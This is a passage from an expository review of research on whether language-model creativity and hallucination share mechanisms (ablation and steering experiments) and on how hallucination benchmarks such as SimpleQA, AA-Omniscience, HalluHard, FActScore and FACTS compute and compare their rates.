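The researchers distinguished convergent creativity, solving a problem correctly within its rules, from divergent creativity, producing different ideas. One test had 199 programming problems with up to five forbidden techniques. It measured divergent creativity as the share of techniques in a model's program that did not appear in about 30 human solutions. The other test asked for stories that met up to 39 requirements, and measured divergent creativity by how rarely word sequences were repeated.

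The table shows the change in divergent creativity compared with the same model without the method. The programming test used three Llama models (1, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B. The story test used the two smaller Llama models and Mistral.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder, −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for Llama, about +2% for Mistral |
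| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for the others |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no clear pattern | Not tested |

None of the methods changed convergent creativity much. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain of Verification helps because its questions lead the model to other solutions. Retrieval may have had only a weak effect because the programming problems were written as short stories and matched poorly with the mostly technical documents.

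However, the experiment did not measure hallucination, so it does not show how many errors each method removed in these models. The divergent scores are also crude. A program could score well for using unusual techniques even if it didn't work, and a string of random words would score very well on the story measure. Still, the results are evidence against the prediction that any method designed to reduce hallucination will reduce variety.

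### Sampling settings and early layers

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) measured both hallucination and creativity in four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model answered each question 50 times, using trivia and search questions chosen because they had at least three accepted answers. The hallucination score was the share of answers that were wrong. The creativity score was the number of different correct answers, after a program grouped those with similar meanings.

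Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 made Llama 3 8B give more varied correct answers and more wrong ones. The paper reporting this result concludes that "creativity always comes with hallucination". But the experiment counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere in its text, so the same answer with different additional remarks could count as two creative answers. Higher temperature also makes such remarks more varied. The experiment shows that temperature affects both scores, as expected from how sampling works, but it doesn't show that a model needs to give wrong answers to produce good ideas.

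He and colleagues also generated answers from earlier layers instead of the last one. They weighted creativity and accuracy equally and looked for the layer with the best combined score. They recommend layer 8 of 32 for Llama 2 7B and layer 4 of 40 for Llama 2 13B. Early layers are not always better, since the best layer in Llama 3 8B was layer 30, close to the end. A different weighting could also change which layer scores best.

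The driving videos made by Fingscheidt and colleagues show why a sampling setting can't separate useful inventions from useless ones. When the program drew from the 200 most probable image patches, the simulated car stopped just behind another car or crashed into it. Engineers who test self-driving software need scenes like this, because real recordings contain few crashes. About 20 seconds later in the same video, a thin skyscraper moved in from the left and turned into a pole. The researchers point out that a crash is rare but possible, while the travelling skyscraper is impossible. Drawing from fewer patches might have prevented the skyscraper, but possibly the crash too.

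They suggest that drawing from about 50 patches gives a useful amount of invention, though they add that as many as 1,000 can still work. This range is only a rough guide because it is based on so few videos.

### Comparing 79 models

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that more imaginative models tended to hallucinate less. They gave 79 models the same 80 tasks, such as solving a problem with a limited set of tools or proposing a hypothesis from supplied evidence, and scored each response for both imagination and hallucination. On each of the 55 tasks where the scores varied enough to compare, models that scored higher for imagination tended to score lower for hallucination, with a median correlation of −0.63.

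Part of this result comes from the scoring. A new idea earned full credit for imagination only if the task allowed it, so an answer that invented a forbidden tool could lose points on both scores. Tang and colleagues tried to correct for this by holding constant the measurements both scores used. They also tried to correct for general ability. Of 189 correlations between particular kinds of imagination and hallucination, 23 passed all their tests, and 22 of those were negative. The other 166 showed no reliable relationship in either direction.

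They call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, which overstates their result, because a correlation does not show that making a model more imaginative would make it more accurate. Their result is compatible with the temperature experiment. Skilled typists are faster and make fewer mistakes than beginners, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, a better model can be more imaginative and more accurate than a weaker one, even if raising its temperature makes it less accurate.

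### Switching off parts of a model

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) looked for a common cause of creativity and hallucination inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the model's running internal state. The researchers treated each attention head and each quarter of an MLP block as one component.

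They used mean ablation, which replaces the numbers a component adds with their average over many texts. If *a*(*x*) is the component's contribution for text *x*, the replacement is

*ā* = E[*a*(*x*′)]

where *x*′ stands for the reference texts. This removes the component's response to the particular text but keeps its usual contribution, so it disturbs the rest of the model less than setting the numbers to zero.

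Glazer and colleagues ablated each component separately while the model wrote stories. They tested the stories in two ways, by measuring how abruptly the meaning changed from sentence to sentence and by having GPT-4 judge them. They selected the ten components in each model whose removal lowered creativity most, then ablated these one at a time while the model answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 from Natural Questions. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one, ignoring details such as capitalization.

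Removing any component might change accuracy by chance, so they also ablated 200 randomly chosen components. Ablating some of the ten creativity components improved accuracy far more than ablating almost any of the random ones. For example, Llama had answered that the canal joining the North Sea at Brunsbüttel was "The Elbe River". With one attention head ablated, it correctly named the Kiel Canal. Ablation hardly changed the length of the answers or the models' ability to predict ordinary text, so neither explains the improvement.

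The paper gives corrected answers for four components in Llama and five in Qwen, apparently the ones that beat the random control. If the control had a 5% false-positive rate, about one component in twenty would beat it by chance, so four or five in ten is good evidence of some overlap. But it also means about half of the components that mattered most for stories had no unusual effect on factual answers.

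Random components are also a weak control. Glazer and colleagues chose the creativity components because removing them had a large effect on the output, while most random components probably have little effect on anything. A fairer comparison would use components that matter as much for some other skill, such as translation, as these do for creativity.

Some of the corrections replaced answers that were already true. When asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, Qwen first answered "clothing", but the expected answer was "skirt". When asked for the decade in which the New Model Army was created, it first gave the year 1645 and then, after ablation, the 1640s. Removing a component that encourages unusual stories may partly make the model better at giving the expected kind of short answer.

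### Pushing a model towards creativity

Glazer and colleagues also used steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's internal state as it generates each token. To find a creative direction, they took 50 sets of three words and asked for stories containing each set, using two different prompts. For "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", the creative prompt ruled out a story about filling a vehicle, while the standard prompt asked for a straightforward story. They averaged the internal states for each type of story and subtracted the standard average from the creative one to get a steering vector *v*. During generation, they added α*v* to the internal state, so a positive α pushed the model towards creativity and a negative α pushed it away.

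| Model | α | TriviaQA accuracy | Story surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering the models away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen, and lowered the surprise score by about a quarter in both. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the models and both scores changed as a result. Steering that only damaged the models would be unlikely to improve their accuracy.

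The trade-off between accuracy and surprise was uneven, though. Pushing Qwen towards creativity lowered its accuracy by 11 points and raised its surprise score by only 5%. With α at −1.5, Llama's surprise score fell by 29% while its accuracy stayed at 50.2%. Making a model less surprising in this way may therefore not make it more accurate.

When the researchers pushed Llama towards creativity along the same direction, its score on another creative task, thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, rose from 19.3 to 28.6. Its score for naming unrelated words hardly changed.

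Finally, they computed a hallucination direction from the models' internal states for right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. They compared it with the creative direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, equivalent to angles of about 42 and 46 degrees, so the two directions are clearly related but far from identical.

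As a control, Glazer and colleagues used a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews. Its similarity to the creative direction was −0.07 in Llama, close to zero as expected for an unrelated property, but −0.46 in Qwen. Seemingly unrelated directions can therefore have similarities far from zero in Qwen, which makes the figure of 0.74 less striking. The hallucination direction may also reflect how obscure a question is, because models get obscure questions wrong more often.

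Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a structural property of current models. They acknowledge that they tested only two models of similar size, measured creativity mainly through story writing, and measured hallucination through short factual questions. A surprising turn in a five-sentence story is very different from a good scientific hypothesis, as a wrong trivia answer is from an unsupported sentence in a long report. The experiments show that the two models use some of the same internal components for surprising stories and wrong answers, but this is far from showing that all useful guesses depend on those components.

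### Keeping the two modes apart

Even if creativity and accuracy depend on the same mechanisms, a developer doesn't have to use the same setting for every request. Steering happens while the model runs, so a program could steer the model away from creativity for trivia questions and apply no steering for stories. In the experiment by Glazer and colleagues, this would have kept the gain of 4 or 5 points without making any story duller. The program would have to recognise which kind of request it had received, and its mistakes would reduce the benefit.

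Instructions can have some of the same effect. The creative direction is the average difference between a model's responses to two prompts, so the wording of a request also moves the model along it. In HIC-Bench, a more relaxed prompt produced more original answers and fewer defective ones, so an instruction to be imaginative doesn't have to increase every kind of error.

Training might separate the creative and factual modes more reliably. Glazer and colleagues suggest sending creative and factual requests through different parts of a model, or training it to discourage the overlap. Neither they nor Banerjee and colleagues trained a model to do this, but Banerjee and colleagues did get Llama and Qwen-Coder to produce more varied work without losing convergent creativity. They found that early layers best predicted divergent creativity, and they strengthened the five most predictive layers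 and weakened the five least predictive. The predictors had to come from the same model, since those built from Llama's work did not help Qwen-Coder. This experiment didn't measure factual errors either.

Requests that need both invention and accuracy are harder. A model that suggests rust sensors for the Tarnley footbridge can invent that idea, but it should report correctly that rust had weakened the cables. A single setting for the whole answer cannot suit both parts. The model could instead draft its ideas freely and then check the factual statements, as in Chain of Verification. To test this, researchers would need to score the quality of each answer's new ideas and the accuracy of its facts, before and after the check.

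## Measuring wrong guesses on factual questions

To find out how often a model states falsehoods, researchers usually ask it many questions that each have one short, known answer. For example, a test writer looks up the year the Tarnley footbridge opened in a reliable source and puts "1931" in the answer key. The model responds to every question, often without web access, and a grader compares its responses with the key. "It opened in 1931" counts as correct, "1913" as wrong and "I don't know" as an abstention. The grader is normally another language model, because correct answers can be worded differently from the key.

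### Three rates from one result

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 test questions correctly, answers 236 incorrectly and abstains on 164. Its rate of wrong answers depends on the denominator.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 236 / 1,000 | 23.6% |
| Attempts | 236 / 836 | 28.2% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 236 / 400 | 59% |

The first rate measures how often a question of this kind will get a false answer. The second shows how far users can trust an answer once they have one. The third shows whether the model tends to guess or abstain when it fails to give the right answer.

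Published "hallucination rates" differ in the same way. Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions in their SimpleQA results. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, divides wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) divide hallucinated claims by the claims they checked in *HalluHard*, a test of longer answers. This is closest to the share of attempts.

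The gap between two models' error rates can depend on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those attempted. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's error rate was 3.7 times GPT-5-mini's across all questions. Among attempted questions, o4-mini got 79% wrong and GPT-5-mini got 57% wrong, a ratio of only 1.4. The gap is larger on the first measure because GPT-5-mini attempted few questions.

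Journalists sometimes misreport what a hallucination rate measures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that this Google model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The figure, from Artificial Analysis, is wrong answers as a share of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Voss also reported that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

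Some tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, also require the model to state its confidence. Their results include a calibration error, the gap between that confidence and how often the model is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error can't replace a count of wrong answers, because a model that was always wrong but gave every answer 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

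### SimpleQA

OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024. One of its questions asks for the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna, the nineteenth-century Mexican general, was vice president. The test writers wanted answers that would not change over time, so the answer key would stay valid.

Models that can search the web score close to the maximum on the test. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%, and that about 3% of the test items are estimated to contain errors. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 97%, and errors in the test could account for more than half of the points that GPT-5 lost. The questions are still hard for models that answer from memory. In a February 2026 run by Kalai and colleagues, the best of four leading models got 71% right.

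### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test for Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis, a language-model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

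The current version, 1.1, came out in October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Models answer without tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. "The early 1930s" might count as a partial answer to the question about the footbridge.

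Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's results page, gives three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The net score rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and treats abstentions as neutral:

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The model with 600 correct and 236 wrong answers would have a net score of 36.4. A model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that gets half the questions right and half wrong. Because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

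In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, was about 57%.

The next table compares this with other models. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a November 2026 post by Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from an October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

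| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 therefore has the best net score despite a hallucination rate about 14 times that of Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Gemini 4 Carbon got 60% of the questions right, it would get about 1.6% wrong. Claude would then give 19 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Gemini would be the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

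The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the model in the first example learns the answers to 100 of the questions it had abstained on. It now has 700 correct answers, 236 wrong ones and 64 abstentions. Its hallucination rate rises from 59% to 79%, because the same 236 wrong answers are now divided by 300 questions instead of 400.

This affects the firm's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 points to the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. The model in the example earned 8.05 points before it learned the 100 answers and 8.07 afterwards. Learning more answers in this way would slightly lower the index of a model with Claude Fable 5.2's results. The net score doesn't have this fault and would rise by ten points in the example.

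Scores have improved quickly. In March 2026 the best net score was 33, on the older and easier set of questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the new version of the test, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse.

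### Telling the model how the test is scored

Because no single penalty suits every use, Kalai and colleagues propose that test writers state the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For example, a question might say that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%, the same threshold as when a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention earns nothing.

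They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If so, the program kept the first answer; otherwise it abstained. This is a simple form of repeated questioning, a common way to find likely errors.

In the first part of the experiment, the questions included no information about scoring. In the second, they included a threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The table shows points per 100 questions for the two lowest penalties, first without the check and then with it.

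| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty of 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 61 | 43 / 52 | 71 / 73 | 46 / 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 42 | 5 / 28 | 50 / 51 | 18 / 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 36 | 2 / 21 | 49 / 51 | 22 / 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 34 | 7 / 14 | 46 / 47 | 14 / 17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores. With no penalty, the score is the percentage of right answers. With a penalty of 1, it is that percentage minus the percentage of wrong answers. GPT-5 therefore gave 44 wrong answers per 100 questions without the check (49 − 5) and 14 with it (42 − 28). The check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones, but accuracy counts only right answers, so GPT-5's score fell by 7 points.

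Once the questions stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties. At zero penalty, this was partly because Kalai and colleagues changed the check. The instructions now told the model never to abstain, so when its answers differed, it chose the better one instead of abstaining. This raised the score by only 1 or 2 points and required at least twice as many answers from the model.

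At a penalty of 1, the check also gave the higher score when the questions did not mention scoring, so the penalty alone was enough to reverse the result. Stating the scoring helped in a different way, by leading the models to adjust their behaviour. Without the check, Grok 4's score at this penalty rose from 2 to 22 when the scoring was stated. Claude Opus 4.5 normally abstained on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the instructions told it to guess. Models therefore differ in accuracy on an ordinary test partly because some are more willing to guess.

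At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. With a penalty of 3, a score is negative only if fewer than 75% of the answers given are right. The models had been told to answer only when they were more than 75% likely to be right, so on average they were overconfident. The score can't show whether they misjudged their own knowledge or judged it well and ignored the instruction.

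Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly may still guess too much in ordinary use. The three grades also don't capture doubt expressed in words. When the researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, DeepSeek gave a wrong answer without qualification, while ChatGPT said the letters could stand for several things and described an incorrect meaning as one of the most common. Both answers count as wrong, although ChatGPT's gives the reader more reason to check.

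### HalluHard

HalluHard tests a common kind of conversation, in which the user asks for an explanation rather than a single fact and then asks follow-up questions. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation contains three answers. The model being tested is instructed to cite a source for every factual claim.

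For the three subjects other than programming, a judging program checks the claims in four steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims that come with a citation. The researchers sample up to five from each answer.
2. The program searches the web for the cited source, refining the search up to five times, and downloads full web pages and PDFs.
3. It selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
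4. A language model decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

In one of the hallucinated claims, a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge." It cited the right paper, but that paper requires answers that do not change. A program that only checked whether the cited paper existed would have accepted this claim.

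To test the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took about ten hours. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict in 87.9%. An older program, SAFE, which uses only the short extracts in search results, agreed with it in 81.8%. The judge is accurate enough to detect large differences between models, but a gap of two or three points may not be meaningful.

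The next table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
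| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search helped a great deal with research papers and medical guidelines, but with it GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on programming. On research papers, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a false reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the source still did not support 51.6% of claims, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often found a paper but could not open the PDF. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these percentages are out of date, but models may continue to be better at finding a source than at reporting it correctly.

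The average combines two kinds of rate. For programming, the judge marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package, import or function call. If each answer contained ten function calls, and each call had an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 40% of answers would count as hallucinated. A rate of 29% can therefore mean far fewer errors per statement in programming than in law.

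Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. The hallucination rate rose during the conversation on the three subjects with citations but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower. A test with only single questions would miss these effects.

HalluHard measures whether the cited source supports a claim, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. The instruction to cite sources may also add to the errors. Naboulsi found that asking for citations more than doubled how often post-trained models invented them. The rates in the table therefore describe answers with citations, and could be lower or higher in conversations without them.

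### Faulty keys, rare facts and refusals

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of a key were wrong, the ranking of models that fail on half the questions would hardly change. But Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to only about 12% of the AA-Omniscience questions, so a 3% error rate in the key could account for a quarter of its wrong answers.

Models may also have seen the questions and answers during training, which would make them look more knowledgeable than they are. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by generating new questions for each round of testing. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the published ones. Across 86 models, the net score averaged 0.2 points lower on the published questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign that models had memorised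 them. But the firm made this comparison when it launched version 1.1, before developers had had much time to train on the published questions, so repeating it a year later would be a stronger test.

The questions are also much harder than the ones people usually ask. Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions from its test because they no longer distinguished between models. A hallucination rate of 59% therefore does not mean that a user will get false answers to 59% of everyday questions, because the model can answer many of those correctly or look them up.

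In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. The models tended to abstain when the work did not exist and guessed more often when it was real. The researchers suggest that a model has usually picked up a little information about a real work, enough to prompt a guess but not a correct answer. A developer who tested only with invented works would therefore overestimate how reliably the model abstains when it lacks the answer.

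Finally, a model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that could probably answer few of the questions correctly, had the third-lowest rate on AA-Omniscience in December, at 8%. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, but its accuracy would also be 0%, so anyone who sees both figures will notice the problem.

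HalluHard's rate is harder to interpret because it has no accuracy score beside it. Fan and colleagues check the same maximum number of claims in every answer, so a model gains little by writing less. But a model that gave only vague, safe statements with correct citations would still score well, even if it left out the dose or deadline the user asked about.

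## Checking generated text against its sources

An answer key works for questions with one short answer, but a summary or report may contain dozens of statements. Evaluators usually check longer text in four steps:

1. They split it into claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. "It reopened on Tuesday" becomes "The Tarnley footbridge reopened on Tuesday".
2. For each claim, they look for the passage in the source that it should rest on.
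3. They decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. They count the claims in each group and divide by the total.

People can do all of this by hand, but language models now do most of it.

### A four-sentence answer

Suppose a resident gives a model the newspaper item about the Tarnley footbridge and asks for a short account of the bridge, including anything else worth knowing. The model writes:

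> The footbridge reopened on Tuesday after eight months of repairs. Rust had weakened its cables, and the work cost £4.2 million. The bridge dates from 1931. Sensors on the cables now warn the council of rust.

These four sentences contain six claims.

| Claim | Compared with the article | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopened on Tuesday. | Supported | Yes |
| The repairs took eight months. | Supported | No, ten |
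| Rust had weakened the cables. | Supported | Yes |
| The work cost £4.2 million. | Contradicted | No, £2.4 million |
| The bridge dates from 1931. | Absent | Yes |
| Sensors warn the council of rust. | Absent | No |

The article does not support three of the six claims, so the hallucination rate per claim is 50%. The rate per sentence is 75%, because three of the four sentences contain an unsupported claim. The rate per answer is 100%. Published tests use all three denominators.

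The rate also depends on how finely someone splits the text into claims. A program that listed four more claims, all obvious ones such as "Tarnley has a footbridge", would lower the rate from 50% to 30% even though the answer stayed the same. Careless splitting can change the meaning, for example by dropping "probably" from a guess.

### Whether an unsupported claim is true and wanted

The source check counts both the 1931 date and the imaginary sensors as unsupported, although only the sensors could mislead the resident. To separate them, an evaluator also has to check whether each unsupported claim is true according to another authority, such as the council's records, and whether the reader wanted information from outside the source.

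The resident asked for anything worth knowing, so the evaluator would record the date as useful and the other two unsupported claims, the cost and the sensors, as harmful. If nobody can establish whether a claim is true, it belongs in a separate group, because counting it as false would overstate the harm. FaithBench's "benign" label makes a similar distinction, though its annotators often disagreed about where to apply it.

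Three of the six claims are false and three lack support, but they are not the same three. "Eight months" is supported but false because it repeats the newspaper's mistake. An evaluator who doubts the source should therefore check some of the supported claims too.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made claim splitting a standard method with *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies, split the text into claims and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. Its sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so grading whole sentences loses a lot of detail.

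FActScore counts a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, and it gives a score of 100% to a biography consisting of one safe claim. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed both weaknesses in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their program, SAFE, has a language model write several Google searches for each claim, read the short extracts in the results and decide whether they support the claim. SAFE searches the web instead of one document, so it mainly tests whether a claim is true. It could therefore help with the second check on claims that a source doesn't mention.

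To discourage very short answers, they also set a number *K* of supported claims that a reader would want. If an answer has *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, its score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*), *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With *K* = 64, an answer with 20 supported claims and no unsupported ones scores 48%, while one with 60 supported claims and 15 unsupported ones scores 86%. That ranking suits someone who wants a broad overview and will check it, but not a patient reading about drug doses.

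SAFE's labels matched those of paid human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE's label was correct in 76.

### The FACTS tests

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) gives a model a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. The test has 1,719 examples, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, law and medicine. A single ungrounded claim makes the whole response fail. If a response contained 20 independent claims, each with a 98.5% chance of being grounded, it would have a 74% chance of passing.

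The judges also disqualify evasive responses. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a reply that the company "faced challenges" is faithful to its financial report but too vague to be useful.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, added three tests and updated the first. The updated Grounding test uses the same questions but replaces the three original judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The researchers also revised the judges' instructions, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The next table compares the best scores at the December 2025 launch with those the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported in March 2026.

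| Test | Task | Best at launch | Best in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Long answers based on a document | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% | GPT-5.2, 76.2% |
| Search | Short answers found with web search | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 85.6% |
| Parametric | Short answers from memory | Gemini 3 Pro, 76.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 78.9% |
| Multimodal | Answers about a picture | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% | Not reported |

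The Multimodal test grades omissions and errors separately. People list the essential facts for each picture, and an answer must cover them without contradicting the list, the picture or common knowledge. One model's description of an alphabet mural included all four essential facts but failed because it got the position and colour of the artist's signature wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (67.7% to 59.9%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% to 58.8%).

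### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has models summarise articles and grades the summaries with its own detection program, HHEM. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Because the hallucination rate leaves out articles that a model declined to summarise, Vectara also publishes an answer rate, which would reveal a model that avoided difficult articles.

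In late 2025 the company replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, because the leading models' scores had become too close to tell apart. Hallucination rates rose as a result. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. Under the instructions, models may not infer anything or use their own knowledge, so a true addition counts against them. A high rate may therefore come partly from additions that some readers would welcome.

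A second Vectara leaderboard uses a different judge, FaithJudge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that this judge is given hallucinations that people have marked in other models' responses to the same article. Its judgements match human ones notably more often than those of earlier automatic methods, but it depends on articles that people have already labelled.

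The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1's rate was 11.9%, but it failed 54% of the examples in FACTS Grounding. The two figures measure different things, since FACTS also counts evasive responses as failures and uses different documents and judges. Neither predicts how often GPT-4.1 would misreport a particular company's documents.

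### Asking for something the document does not contain

A model that reports figures correctly may still invent one when the document has none. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tests this with 204 questions about figures missing from the target document, such as the Tarnley bridge's weight limit when the article never mentions one. The test places long blocks of text at the beginning, middle and end of the context window, the text a model can read at once.

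In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 avoided inventing evidence in every case, GPT-5.5 in 98.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 worked as an agent, so its result may partly reflect the tools and extra steps available to it. The test covers only missing information, not how often these models misread a figure that is present.

### Legal research tools

Legal research tools are supposed to prevent invented citations by searching a database of real cases and laws before they answer. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for its tool, Lexis+ AI. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, using 202 questions that they had registered in advance:

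- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exams.
- 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a law that had changed over time.
- 30 asked for simple facts about cases.
- 22 contained a false premise.

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters tools and to GPT-4 without a legal database. They graded every answer by hand on whether it was correct and whether its citations supported its main claims. Two graders agreed on about 85% of a sample.
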